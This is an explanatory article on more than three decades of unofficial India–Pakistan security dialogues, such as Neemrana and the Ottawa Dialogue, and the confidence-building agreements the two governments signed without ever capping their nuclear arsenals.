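# Decades of unofficial India–Pakistan security dialogue without arms control agreements

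## Unofficial dialogue, and the dispute between India and Pakistan

Since October 1991, retired diplomats, military officers and scholars from India and Pakistan have met unofficially, often in third countries, to discuss nuclear weapons, the disputed territory of Kashmir and what to do in a crisis. Such meetings are usually called Track II diplomacy. Over the same years, the two governments have signed several agreements to lower the risk of war by misunderstanding, but none that limits how many nuclear weapons or missiles either country may hold. Both arsenals are far larger than when the meetings began.

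### Who talks, and with what authority

Track I is ordinary diplomacy, in which serving representatives of two governments talk on instructions and can make agreements that bind their states. The main India–Pakistan example is the Composite Dialogue, a programme of official talks most active from 2004 to 2008. Deccan Herald's *War of words in public goes on, but India-Pakistan hold non-official talks* lists its eight subjects: peace and security, Kashmir, the Siachen glacier (where the two armies face each other at high altitude), a river project at Wullar lake, the boundary at the tidal inlet of Sir Creek, trade, terrorism and drug trafficking, and friendly exchanges. India suspended the process after gunmen from Lashkar-e-Tayyiba, a militant group based in Pakistan, attacked Mumbai in November 2008. According to Hindustan Times' *Indian government not participating or supporting Track 2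 contacts*, there has been no formal and structured dialogue since. That account omits the rounds the two foreign ministries held in 2011 and 2012, but nothing comparable happened in the following decade.

Track II participants hold no office and speak for themselves. CIPS's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015) describes the method as influential people from different sides of a conflict meeting unofficially to discuss the issues and try to develop new ideas together for managing or resolving it. According to Arab News, the first notable case between India and Pakistan was the Neemrana Dialogue, which began in 1991 at a fort in Rajasthan. Many participants have only recently left government. George Shultz, a former US secretary of state, once sponsored a session of the Ottawa Dialogue, a Track II series on the two countries' nuclear relationship. In the foreword to *Track Two Diplomacy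 in Theory and Practice* (Stanford University Press), he recalled that it brought together retired people who had recently held very senior positions on these questions. Such people know the files and can telephone their successors, but they cannot promise anything on their governments' behalf.

The practice is older than the name, which dates from the Cold War. In 1980 about forty people met at the Esalen Institute in California to discuss unofficial contacts with the Soviet Union, after Washington had cut off cultural and educational exchanges over the invasion of Afghanistan. One of them was Joseph Montville, a Middle East specialist at the State Department. Montville recounts in *Track II Diplomacy* that he called his own job "Track One diplomacy" and what the others were doing "Track Two". The term reached print in 1981, in a *Foreign Policy* article he wrote with the psychiatrist William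 Davidson. The article defined it in loose and hopeful terms as unofficial, unstructured contact, based on the assumption that goodwill and reasonableness can ease a conflict.

By 1987 Montville had tightened his 1981 definition of Track II. His 2006 essay *Track Two Diplomacy* quotes the later version, in which Track II helps leaders by exploring possible solutions out of public view and without formal bargaining, and is "in no way a substitute" for official relations. Shultz admitted that as secretary of state he was often wary of Track II because he feared it would interfere with official diplomacy, and that he changed his mind only after leaving office. The India–Pakistan meetings resemble the 1987 definition much more than the 1981 one, because the retired generals who argue about missile deployments there are not relying mainly on goodwill.

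Track 1.5 talks are unofficial, but some serving officials take part in a private capacity. Governments care about the label, as a meeting in Colombo in June 2026 showed. Yousaf (2026) reported in a Pakistani newspaper article, *Pakistan, India hold Colombo dialogue*, that foreign ministry officials from both countries attended, and called the meeting Track 1.5. Two Indian reports, Hindustan Times' *India, Pak conduct Track 2 diplomacy* (2026) and NDTV's *Generals, Envoys, Lanka Hotel*, named the delegates, only one of whom was a serving official, Sajjad Haider Khan, a director general in Pakistan's foreign ministry. The Indian delegates were a former army chief, a former general secretary of the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) and a retired ambassador.

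All three reports rest on anonymous sources, but the lists that give names deserve more weight. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, denied on the record that there was any official participation, and Indian government sources told NDTV that the talks therefore did not count as Track 1.5. If one serving official is enough to make talks Track 1.5, these talks qualified. New Delhi's position is that "terrorism and talks cannot go together", so an Indian official attending in any claimed capacity would have been an embarrassment.

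A back channel, unlike Track II, consists of secret talks between envoys whom the leaders have authorised to negotiate, although newspapers often use the term for any quiet meeting (the Hindustan Times report applies it to Colombo). Its attraction, according to The American, a small magazine, is that the two sides can bargain without having to confirm that they are doing so. The best-known example ran from 2004 to 2007 between envoys of Prime Minister Manmohan Singh of India and General Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's ruler. It produced a broad framework for Kashmir that stayed within both sides' red lines, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2016), but the two governments never signed it. More recently, informal contacts between senior security officials in third countries led to a renewed ceasefire in Kashmir in February 2021, as Hindustan Times reports. That ceasefire should not be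 credited to Track II, whose participants also meet secretly abroad but have no mandate to negotiate.

### Notice of a missile test, and a cap on missiles

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is an agreed step that lowers the risk of one side misreading the other's actions but does not limit weapons. An arms control agreement limits the number, type, deployment or testing of weapons.

India and Pakistan have agreed to notify each other before testing ballistic missiles, which gives officers who detect a launch a reason not to take it for an attack. *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), Dalia Dassa Kaye's study for RAND, lists the agreement among the CBMs then in operation. It restricts the two countries very little, since each may test as often as it likes, build as many missiles as it can afford and deploy them where it wants, provided it gives notice of the tests. A hotline also reduces the risk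 of misunderstanding without limiting weapons. The two armies' directors general of military operations still speak on theirs every Tuesday, according to Hindustan Times, even though no structured official talks are under way.

If the two governments instead agreed to deploy no more than a hundred ballistic missiles each, they would have to settle which missiles count. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that both countries field missiles able to carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so a cap aimed at nuclear forces would also reduce conventional ones. Both are also pursuing missiles that carry several warheads for separate targets. India has recently fielded one, the Agni-V, while Pakistan's Ababeel has succeeded in only a few tests. With such missiles, a cap on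 missiles would no longer limit the number of warheads.

India and Pakistan would also need a way to check that each was complying with a cap. New START, the last treaty to cap American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and it required both to declare what they had. India and Pakistan would need something similar, but RAND found their intelligence services hostile even to confidence-building measures that called for more openness about military budgets and doctrines. A cap would also take away something each military wants, whereas giving notice of a test does not.

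The two categories overlap somewhat. RAND also counts as CBMs some "constraint measures" on military exercises along the international border. These measures restrict what armies may do and where, though they don't require either side to give up weapons.

### The dispute

Britain divided its Indian empire in 1947 into India, with a Hindu majority, and Pakistan, as a homeland for the subcontinent's Muslims. Kashmir had a Muslim majority and a Hindu ruler, who joined India after tribesmen from Pakistan invaded. The two new states fought their first war over it. Today, as Arab News' *Pakistan to send climate minister to India for SCO cultural dialogue* (2026) puts it, both claim the region in full and administer it in part. The military line between their shares is the Line of Control. (China holds a further piece, which India also claims.)

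India and Pakistan fought over Kashmir again in 1965. The 1971 war began in East Pakistan, which broke away to become Bangladesh. India held a series of nuclear tests in May 1998, and Pakistan responded with its own within three weeks. Although both countries now openly had nuclear weapons, they fought again a year later, when Pakistani troops crossed the Line of Control near Kargil and the two armies battled for the heights there. By then, the Track II meetings had been going on for almost eight years.

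Since 1989 the conflict has mostly taken the form of insurgency in Indian-held Kashmir and militant attacks there and in Indian cities. India holds Pakistan's army and intelligence service responsible for the groups behind many of these attacks, but Pakistan denies responsibility. The attacks have repeatedly stopped diplomacy. An Indian opinion piece, The Quint's *SCO Summit* (2026), recounts the recent sequence. Prime Minister Narendra Modi visited his Pakistani counterpart on Christmas Day 2015, and within ten days militants attacked the Pathankot airbase. Modi persisted with diplomacy for some months, until an attack at Uri in September 2016 ended the effort. The Pulwama attack of 2019 led to an Indian air strike inside Pakistan, and that August India infuriated Pakistan by changing Kashmir's constitutional status. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, near Pahalgam in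 Kashmir, and in May the two countries fought for four days.

India has nearly six times Pakistan's population and an economy roughly ten times as large. Pakistan's strategists see nuclear weapons as their answer to an Indian army they could not hope to equal, so any proposal to limit those weapons looks one-sided to Pakistan. India prefers to deal with its neighbours in bilateral talks, in which, RAND observes, its dominance is assured. India has also wanted a broad programme of confidence-building measures before the hardest subjects are discussed, while Pakistan has wanted to put Kashmir at the centre. The Carnegie Endowment describes Pakistan's army as holding a veto over national security, so a retired Pakistani general may be a more useful Track II contact than a former minister.

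India also has a second rival, China. Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 India had about 190 nuclear warheads, up slightly from a year earlier, and Pakistan had about 170, roughly unchanged. China had about 620, up from around 600. Over the past decade India has put more of its effort into longer-range weapons apparently meant for China, although Pakistan remains a major factor in its planning. An Indian force large enough to deter China will look excessive to Pakistan, and a limit that suited Pakistan would leave India further behind China.

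Kristensen and Korda estimate these figures mainly from what analysts can observe of each country's forces and from how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium it has probably produced, so a gap of twenty warheads is not reliable. The trends are clearer. Pakistan is accumulating material for more weapons. India has long been thought to keep its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, but it may have begun to send a few warheads to sea on a submarine.

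### More than three decades of talks, and no limits

By around 1997, South Asia already had more than forty unofficial initiatives, according to Shah's *Non-Official Dialogue between India and Pakistan*. The India–Pakistan dialogues have outlasted every breakdown in official relations. By April 2026, Indian and Pakistani experts, parliamentarians and former diplomats had met at least four times since the fighting of May 2025, according to Hindustan Times, and another meeting followed in Colombo in June.

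People who know these meetings well disagree about their worth. Ahmad (2016), in *Track-Two Dialogue in the India-Pakistan Context*, calls them an important way to explore policy options on subjects such as Siachen and cross-border terrorism. Kanwal (2011), an Indian brigadier, is more skeptical. In *India Pakistan Track II Peace Making Efforts*, he writes that participants agree comprehensive confidence-building measures are needed and go home happy, while the sponsors hope to raise money for the next round. Misri told reporters in 2026 that such meetings "don't hold much value" for his government.

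There are four main explanations for so much talk and no limits on weapons:

1. The unofficial talks took the place of official ones, because they let both governments appear to be engaged while they put off real negotiation (displacement).
2. The dialogues kept people on the two sides in contact when official relations broke down, and treaties were never the right measure of them.
3. Ideas and people passed from the dialogues into government (transfer), but slowly, and so far the results have been CBMs.
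4. The two governments would have refused limits whatever anyone said in the dialogues, because of Kashmir, the Pakistani army's power and India's concern with China.

More than one of these answers could be true. The question may also be badly put, because the claim that India and Pakistan have few agreements itself needs checking. It depends partly on where CBMs stop and arms control starts, and a signed text that restrains armies without reducing them could count as either. It also depends on the comparison. Washington and Moscow capped their nuclear forces by treaty for most of the half-century after 1972, and India and Pakistan have agreed to little by comparison. But New START expired in February 2026, and SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) noted in June that it had no successor. At that point no two nuclear-armed states had a treaty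 in force that capped the nuclear weapons of either. India and China, which also have a disputed border and a history of war, have never had one.

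## Who met, who paid, and what the dialogues proposed

### Neemrana

The first regular India–Pakistan dialogue grew out of a war scare in the spring of 1990. An insurgency was spreading in Kashmir, and the US government feared that the two countries would fight a war that could turn nuclear. It sent Robert Gates, then deputy national security adviser, to Islamabad and New Delhi. According to Shah, Gates's proposals included an unofficial dialogue that would let the two sides communicate even when official contact broke down.

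The US Information Service (USIS), which handled American public diplomacy abroad, ran initial discussions that year for Indian and Pakistani experts on nuclear nonproliferation, confidence-building and economic cooperation. It then sponsored the first Neemrana session, which the Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2018) dates to October 1991. The session was modelled on the Dartmouth Conference, where prominent Americans and Soviets had met since 1960. American foundations and German non-governmental organisations later took over the funding.

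USIS wanted former officials because it expected them to reach serving policymakers quickly in a crisis. Shah calls this the "old boys net" theory and doubts it. He argues that in both countries a few people at the top make strategic policy in secret, and that former foreign secretaries and army chiefs are outsiders. Their connections may get them personal favours but not a say in nuclear policy. If he is right, the choice of members gave the dialogue less influence than its sponsors hoped.

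Each country sent a team. Khaled Ahmed, a Pakistani journalist and former member, wrote that the organisers had picked the teams to cover the range of opinion on each side, but that the range was not very broad and both teams upheld their national positions. He saw an advantage in this, since the governments could then treat the meetings as a useful parallel process. But he wrote that it also led members to hide their own views behind the collective one and to reject ideas because, they said, the political environment at home would not allow them.

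The membership hardly changed from year to year. One member told Shah that new members would erode the understanding the teams had built, while a former American diplomat thought the group badly needed them. Members lost prestige when they left a dialogue, so organisers found it awkward to drop anyone.

The sessions were private, but members regularly reported on them to both governments and wrote in the press about the ideas discussed. Members also brought together groups of scientists, businesspeople, Kashmiri leaders and women. The teams wrote joint papers on Kashmir and on nuclear questions. The Kashmir paper, which they had sent to both governments by 1997, set out options for resolving the dispute.

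The two governments helped mainly by granting visas. This was a concession, because travel restrictions kept most Indians and Pakistanis apart. Shah reports that visa procedures and harassing inquiries by security agencies kept many people out of other exchanges. A government could stop a session on its own soil just by refusing visas. Neemrana also had some official recognition. When it resumed in Islamabad in 2018 after a gap of several years, Pakistan's foreign secretary gave a dinner for the delegates.

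Sources disagree about how American Neemrana was. Dawn describes its origins as Western, and *Talking to the Enemy* (Kaye 2007) also reports US government sponsorship. TCA Raghavan, a former Indian high commissioner to Pakistan quoted by Firstpost, said that third parties had funded most of the other dialogues, whereas Neemrana had "more India-Pakistan character". If he meant funding, this does not fit the 1990s, when the US government and later foreign foundations paid for Neemrana. His description fits better with how the dialogue worked, since its members came as two national teams and both foreign ministries associated themselves with it, which set it apart from the dozen or more other initiatives.

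Kaye records the judgement that Neemrana had lost momentum by the mid-1990s and had no measurable effect on policy. The date may be a little early, since Shah found the group still at work in 1997. Shah could not tell whether either government had used the group's proposals, and one South Asian scholar told him that Neemrana could achieve nothing more than it already had. Any effect would have been hard to measure, because members passed on much of what they heard to officials in private conversations. Kaye is less critical of the South Asian dialogues as a whole, which she finds somewhat more effective than those in the Middle East.

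### The dialogues that followed

Neemrana covered the whole India–Pakistan relationship, but some later groups concentrated on weapons. The Shanghai Process, which also included Chinese and American participants, ran from 1994 to 2000. It worked on proposals about missiles and about fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in warheads. A limit on either would have been arms control. But details of the discussions leaked. Critics had already complained that secret meetings invited suspicion in countries prone to conspiracy theories. But a former American diplomat told Shah that the two governments let Neemrana continue partly because its privacy spared them embarrassment. A leak therefore threatened official tolerance of a dialogue as well as the participants' reputations.

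The Balusa Group was a smaller circle of retired generals, diplomats and other public figures. Shirin Tahir-Kheli, a Pakistani-American scholar who had served in the US government, convened it in the 1990s. Among other things, its members promoted a gas pipeline to India through Pakistan.

The Cooperative Monitoring Center at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory in Albuquerque, invited Indian and Pakistani officers and scholars to study how sensors, inspections and data exchanges could verify an agreement if their governments ever made one.

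The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, had a programme for visiting fellows from the region. It turned to workshops after a crisis that began in December 2001, when gunmen attacked India's parliament and both armies mobilised. A second attack, on the families of Indian soldiers in May 2002, renewed fears of war. Two American organisations, the Carnegie Corporation and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, funded the workshops, which Stimson's co-founder Michael Krepon described in *Nuclear Risk-Reduction Redux in South Asia* (2010).

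Participants in the 2002 workshop worked through one scenario in which an attack by militants led to escalation and another in which a conventional war led to a nuclear exchange. Such discussions were unusual at the time, even in Track II. Krepon believes that both governments approved the workshop partly because the first scenario involved extremists acting outside government control, a possibility neither could dismiss any longer. The participants endorsed 37 items of work for their governments. A second workshop in 2003 used scenarios of nuclear terrorism and produced a shorter list, which included risk reduction centres to pass notifications between the two capitals.

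After a visit to the region in September 1992, George Perkovich of the W. Alton Jones Foundation and Chris Smith of King's College London planned a summer school to give young scholars, scientists and journalists a technical grounding in arms control. By 1997, about 150 Indians and Pakistanis had attended the school and a similar winter workshop. But an American foundation officer complained to Shah that none of them had spoken up when India debated the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would have banned all nuclear test explosions. Others complained that the largely American faculty had an anti-nuclear bias. In response, the organisers replaced nuclear arms control on the syllabus with broader subjects such as "cooperative security".

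The Chaophraya Dialogue, now called the Chao Track, is a more recent general forum. The Jinnah Institute's *Track II Dialogues* gives the conference statement from the forum's thirteenth round, held in Bangkok in January 2014. Over two days, participants reviewed relations between the two countries, nuclear stability, Afghanistan and how to calm the Line of Control. The organisers encourage participants to share each round's conclusions with their governments.

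| Dialogue | Organisers and funders | Years | Participants | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neemrana | USIS, then American foundations and German organisations | From 1991, with gaps | Former officials and officers, some journalists and academics | Kashmir, nuclear questions, trade |
| Shanghai Process | Foreign sponsors | 1994–2000 | Indians, Pakistanis, Chinese and Americans | Missiles, fissile material |
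| Balusa Group | Shirin Tahir-Kheli (convener) | From the 1990s | Retired generals, diplomats and other public figures | Security, energy |
| Stimson Center | Carnegie Corporation and Nuclear Threat Initiative, for the workshops | Fellows from the 1990s; workshops in 2002 and 2003 | Visiting fellows; former officials and officers | Confidence-building, nuclear risk reduction |
| Sandia | US government laboratory | From the 1990s | Officers and scholars on visits | Monitoring and verification |
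| Chaophraya (Chao Track) | Jinnah Institute, among others | Thirteen rounds by January 2014; continues | Senior Indians and Pakistanis | Nuclear stability, Afghanistan, Line of Control |
| Ottawa Dialogue | University of Ottawa, with Canadian, Danish and US government money and private foundations | Nuclear talks from 2009 | About 70 people across several groups | Nuclear, conventional, maritime and intelligence questions |

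### Foreign money and the people without it

Nearly all of these dialogues depended on foreign funders. Shah, writing in 1997, lists the Ford, W. Alton Jones and Rockefeller foundations along with German, Japanese, Canadian and Australian organisations, and concludes that the dialogues would not have taken place without them. Local money was hard to find because both governments treated security as a matter for the state alone, and Pakistan's smaller private sector could not match what Indians might raise. Kanwal explains that hostility between the two establishments usually pushed the meetings into third countries, and that Kathmandu was long the favourite.

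Many South Asians suspected that the Americans were funding the dialogues to impose their own policy, which in the 1990s was to keep India and Pakistan from becoming open nuclear powers. American funders thought the suspicion reflected a colonial mentality. But it had some basis, since the US government had made nonproliferation a priority in the region and the summer school's first syllabus was about nuclear arms control.

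One forum, the Pakistan-India People's Forum for Peace and Democracy, operated without foreign or government money. It drew trade unionists, artists, academics, activists and former civil servants, 300 of whom met in Calcutta in December 1996. Its aims included regional disarmament, a ban on producing fissile material and balanced cuts in conventional forces. These arms control aims were more ambitious than anything Neemrana is known to have proposed, but the forum's participants had much less access to government than Neemrana's.

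Pakistan's foreign ministry called the Forum's convention in February 1995 "inappropriate", but a few days later it was willing to describe a multinational meeting in Goa as Track II diplomacy. The following year, the Forum's Islamabad chapter held a seminar on India's Prithvi missile and how Pakistan should respond. Some Urdu newspapers ran headlines calling for the speakers' execution.

A retired general who valued his access to the army had reason to avoid that kind of attention. The well-connected groups feared the press and the ministries, but they did not avoid the subject of weapons entirely. In 2011, a group that included a former commander of India's nuclear forces proposed limits on particular missiles.

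### How the Ottawa Dialogue worked

Peter Jones, a professor at the University of Ottawa, convened that group. According to Chatham House, he had spent fourteen years in the Canadian public service, half of them working for the prime minister's national security adviser. He had served on Canada's delegation to the negotiations for the Open Skies treaty, which allows unarmed observation flights over other countries' territory. The University of Ottawa's *Unofficial diplomacy* dates the organisation he leads to 2007.

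The nuclear group first met in Ottawa in April 2009, five months after the Mumbai attacks halted the Composite Dialogue. Rediff reports that the second round took place in Bangkok that December and the third in Copenhagen in June 2010. CIPS's *Afghan President Hamid Karzai Endorses Ottawa Dialogue* records that separate groups dealt with conventional forces and maritime questions. Retired intelligence chiefs had their own group, and the University of Ottawa published their joint paper on how the two services could cooperate against terrorism. The conventional group met in Lahore in 2012 and agreed on a proposal to demilitarise Siachen, according to the University of Ottawa's *India–Pakistan experts agree on confidence-building measures at Lahore meeting* (2012).

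The nuclear group included people who had worked on nuclear policy in government. Vijay Shankar, a retired vice admiral, had commanded India's Strategic Forces Command. Brigadier Feroz Khan had directed arms control at the Strategic Plans Division, the body that manages Pakistan's arsenal. Tariq Osman Hyder, who wrote a background paper for the 2011 meeting, had led Pakistan's side in the official nuclear talks of June 2004 (*Joint Statement of India-Pakistan Expert-Level Talks on Nuclear CBMs*, 2004). Four former foreign secretaries attended in 2011, three of them Pakistani.

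Like Neemrana, the group tended to invite the same people back. Happymon Jacob, an Indian scholar who took part, published the attendance lists for Copenhagen and the next round, at Stanford University in Palo Alto. Of the sixteen Copenhagen participants named in Jacob (2010), *'Ottawa Dialogue'*, ten attended the Stanford round, and another four were still members but could not come.

Members wrote papers beforehand, met in plenary and continued in smaller working groups between sessions. At a related three-day meeting of retired officers and diplomats in Bangkok, some of the discussion echoed the official arguments over Siachen and terrorism, according to the Atlantic Council's *Dealing with Strategic Uncertainty*. George Shultz hosted the Palo Alto meeting, and Condoleezza Rice and William Perry, former US secretaries of state and defence, joined the discussions. Jahangir's World Times'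 *OTTAWADIALOGUE Recommends Indo-Pak N-agreements* lists the Canadian and Danish foreign ministries, the United States Institute of Peace, a centre at the Pentagon's National Defense University, the Hewlett Foundation and Stanford's Hoover Institution as sponsors, but no Indian or Pakistani body.

The United States Institute of Peace's *Ottawa Dialogue Recommends Nuclear Agreements for India and Pakistan* (2011) explains that participants might take the proposals to officials as private recommendations. Jones told the University of Ottawa that "we try to feed our ideas into the process quietly". But the nuclear group published its main lists with the members' names attached, so readers can compare what it proposed with what the governments then did.

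### What the Ottawa group proposed, 2010 to 2013

Oneindia's *University of Ottawa organises Indo-Pak nuke ties discussion* (2010) gives the five measures the group adopted at Copenhagen:

1. a shared vocabulary of nuclear terms;
2. the lowest possible alert level for all nuclear weapons in peacetime;
3. nuclear risk reduction centres, at first to handle notifications under existing agreements;
4. official talks on how new technologies affect stability; and
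5. the addition of cruise missiles to the existing arrangement for notifying ballistic missile tests.

These are all plainly CBMs except the agreed alert levels, which are harder to classify because they would restrict how each country deploys its weapons but not how many it has.

The Palo Alto statement of July 2011 went much further. *Nuclear Confidence-building in South Asia* (Jacob 2011) includes the full text, which contains 25 measures. Eighteen are CBMs or forms of civilian cooperation, and four would limit weapons. The other three fall in between because they would restrict how the two countries test missiles or store warheads. The table groups related measures and includes those from 2010.

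| Measure | Year | Kind | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary of nuclear terms | 2010, 2011 | CBM | No agreement |
| Notice of cruise missile tests | 2010, 2011 | CBM | No agreement; the arrangement still covers only ballistic missiles |
| Earlier notice of missile tests, and advance notice of new systems | 2011 | CBM | No agreement |
| Nuclear risk reduction centres | 2010, 2011 | CBM | The governments have not set them up |
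| Better-protected hotlines, daily contact on request, a standing means of consultation | 2011 | CBM | The army hotline still works; no agreement on the additions |
| Official talks on doctrine, missile defence and new technologies | 2010 (technologies only), 2011 | CBM | Rounds of nuclear talks in 2011 and 2012, but no regular series |
| Assurances against surprise nuclear attack, and against striking sensitive targets in a conventional war | 2011 | CBM | No agreement |
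| Civilian cooperation on nuclear accidents, regulation, reactor safety, farming and medicine | 2011 | CBM | No agreement |
| Low alert levels, or warheads kept apart from missiles | 2010, 2011 | Borderline | No agreement; India may now send a few warheads to sea |
| No missile tests in periods of tension | 2011 | Borderline | No agreement; Pakistan tested missiles in the crisis of May 2025 |
| Missile tests only from notified ranges and in notified directions | 2011 | Borderline | No agreement |
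| No deployment of tactical nuclear weapons | 2011 | Limit | Pakistan deployed a short-range nuclear missile |
| Retirement of Pakistan's Hatf-1 and India's Prithvi-1 missiles | 2011 | Limit | No agreement |
| Hatf-2 and Prithvi-2 for conventional warheads only | 2011 | Limit | No agreement |
| No missiles with several nuclear warheads | 2011 | Limit | India has fielded one; Pakistan is testing one |

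The four limits were modest. None would have capped warheads, missiles as a whole or fissile material. Each side would have given up one type of missile, which avoided having to fix a ratio between unequal forces. The two types, the Hatf-1 and Prithvi-1, were among the oldest and shortest-ranged missiles in the two arsenals.

The ban on tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range weapons for use on the battlefield, would have required more of Pakistan. Pakistan had first tested one, the Nasr, in April 2011, less than three months before the meeting. Retired Pakistani officials therefore endorsed a ban on a kind of weapon that their own army was developing, and Pakistan later deployed the Nasr. Ernie Regehr, a Canadian arms control specialist who observed the meeting, wrote in Disarming Conflict's *The Mumbai attacks, South Asia's nuclear confrontation, and the "Ottawa Dialogue"* (2011)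 that short-range weapons particularly worried the participants and that Pakistan was developing them to counter India's planned missile defences.

The Ottawa group's members wanted India and Pakistan to promise not to test missiles during a crisis. But on 3 May 2025, between the Pahalgam attack and the four days of fighting, Pakistan test-fired the Hatf-2, which it calls the Abdali.

The timing in 2011 was better than usual. The two foreign secretaries had met in Islamabad in late June and agreed to pursue new nuclear CBMs. Bombs killed people in Mumbai within a week of the Palo Alto meeting, but India did not break off contact, and the foreign ministers met that month. The group met again in Copenhagen on 11 and 12 December 2011, two weeks before official talks on nuclear and conventional CBMs were due in Islamabad. Frank Klotz, in *India, Pakistan, and Nuclear Confidence Building*, urged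 both governments to seriously consider the group's recommendations. He had led the US Air Force command responsible for nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

In December the members asked for less on alert levels than they had in 2010, when their first list covered all nuclear weapons. According to The Hindu, they recommended that the two countries keep only their land-based arsenals off alert, with warheads kept apart from the missiles, and left sea-based systems and nuclear-armed cruise missiles to official talks. The likely reason is that a submarine on patrol cannot leave its warheads on land. Klotz reports that they also wanted the governments to discuss keeping future forces at the lowest level consistent with national security. That wording would have let each government decide what its security needed.

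The University of Ottawa's *Ottawa Dialogue makes further recommendations on India-Pakistan nuclear agreements* (June 2012) lists recommendations made in Copenhagen for the next official talks. They covered military questions, the safe running of nuclear power plants and how to deal with the consequences of an accident. The two governments held another round of nuclear talks that December but reached no new agreement.

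The official nuclear talks had lapsed by October 2013, when the group announced its "Elements of Strategic Stability in South Asia". The University of Ottawa's *India–Pakistan experts agree on steps to lower nuclear tension* (2013) describes the document as a series of steps to lower nuclear tension and achieve "stabilizing reductions". Neither government made any reductions. At the start of 2013, SIPRI estimated that India had 90 to 110 warheads and Pakistan 100 to 120, far fewer than it estimates for 2026.

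India and Pakistan have kept to one restraint that the Ottawa members encouraged them to continue in the Palo Alto statement, their moratoria on nuclear tests. Neither country is known to have conducted one since May 1998. Both governments had announced the moratoria more than ten years before the group first met, so it can't take credit for this.

Krepon had expected little from the exercise. He wrote that the preparatory work on risk reduction had already been done, and he called the 2010 list "indistinguishable" from those Stimson's workshops had drawn up years earlier. The criticism fits that list, but he made it a year before the Palo Alto statement, which included limits on named missiles. He believed India did not think such measures worth much effort, because they would not change the behaviour of Pakistan's security services or of the militants who set off the crises. He also believed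 Pakistan's army was more interested in modernising its nuclear forces and countering an Indian plan for rapid conventional attack.

SIPRI (2021) cites a finding by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, that the long and troubled history of confidence-building measures (CBMs) had contributed to "CBM fatigue". SIPRI responded by inviting experts from China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States to a new series of interviews and workshops on the subject.

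## What the two governments signed, and what they did not

Between 1988 and 2007, India and Pakistan agreed on ten measures meant to make war between them less likely. Four of these predate the first meeting of the Neemrana dialogue in October 1991, so it cannot have produced them. Most of the ten still operate in some form, but the two governments have announced no new nuclear measure since February 2007.

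| Measure | Date | Before Neemrana? | Means of checking | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to attack nuclear facilities | 31 December 1988 | Yes | None | Both sides exchanged lists on 1 January |
| Hotline between directors general of military operations | Re-established 1990 | Yes | Not needed | In weekly use |
| Advance notice of military exercises | 6 April 1991 | Yes | Each side's own surveillance | In force; India alleged a breach in September |
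| Prevention of airspace violations | 6 April 1991 | Yes | Each side's own radar | In force; no known withdrawal |
| Declaration on chemical weapons | 19 August 1992 | No | None, until a global treaty brought inspections | The global treaty now binds both |
| Lahore memorandum | 21 February 1999 | No | None | Partly carried out |
| Hotline between foreign secretaries | Agreed 2004 | No | Not needed | No known use in a crisis |
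| Advance notice of ballistic missile tests | 3 October 2005 | No | Each side's own surveillance | Renews automatically; gaps in compliance |
| Coast guard communication link | 3 October 2005 | No | Not needed | Unclear |
| Agreement on nuclear weapon accidents | 21 February 2007 | No | None | Last announced term ended in February 2022 |

### Nuclear sites, exercises and airspace

The agreement not to attack nuclear facilities grew out of fear of an air raid. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Pakistan then received intelligence reports that India might bomb its uranium enrichment plants. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) recounts that at a 1983 meeting in Vienna, Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would respond to such an attack by striking nuclear facilities in Mumbai.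 In December 1985, Rajiv Gandhi, India's prime minister, and General Zia-ul-Haq, Pakistan's president, publicly promised not to attack each other's nuclear sites. Officials needed three rounds of talks to put the promise into writing.

The non-attack agreement between India and Pakistan has only three articles. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988) reproduces the text, which commits each country to refrain from "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" the other's nuclear installations. These include reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of significant quantities of radioactive material. Every 1 January, each government must give the other the latitude and longitude of its sites, and it must report any change. The agreement does not require either country to close a plant, stop producing fissile material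 or admit an inspector.

Pakistan had wanted a clause on regular contacts to oversee the agreement. India suspected that Pakistan would use the clause to introduce the mutual inspections it had long proposed, and Pakistan dropped the demand. As a result, the two governments have no standing body in which to question each other's lists. Each has doubted that the other's list is complete, according to NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*. The lists are secret, so outsiders cannot confirm whether they are complete, but Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024) cites research which found that the lists omit newly built facilities.

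On 1 January 2026, each foreign ministry handed its list of nuclear installations and facilities to a diplomat from the other country's mission, as Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (2026). It was the 35th consecutive exchange, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026), and it came less than eight months after the two countries had fought for four days. Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time* (2024) calls the agreement the only bilateral instrument that India and Pakistan have unfailingly implemented.

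Toby Dalton, an American nuclear policy analyst quoted in the Stimson paper, thinks the exchange has become so routine that it has little practical meaning for security. Mehmood replies that, under the agreement, a commander who wants to bomb a nuclear site has to seek permission from the political leadership, which leaves more time for diplomacy. His argument is plausible, but confirming it would take evidence from inside both command systems.

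The fighting of May 2025 strained the ban on attacks more than it did the exchange of lists. Khan's *Why Kirana Hills Matters* (2026) explains the nuclear history of Kirana Hills, close to Pakistan's Mushaf air base at Sargodha. India's air force denied at the time that it had hit the hills. In August 2026 General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff during the fighting, gave a different account, reported in The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026). He said India had sent a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to attack, to look for Pakistani radars near Sargodha, and that it might have come down on the hills after finding none.

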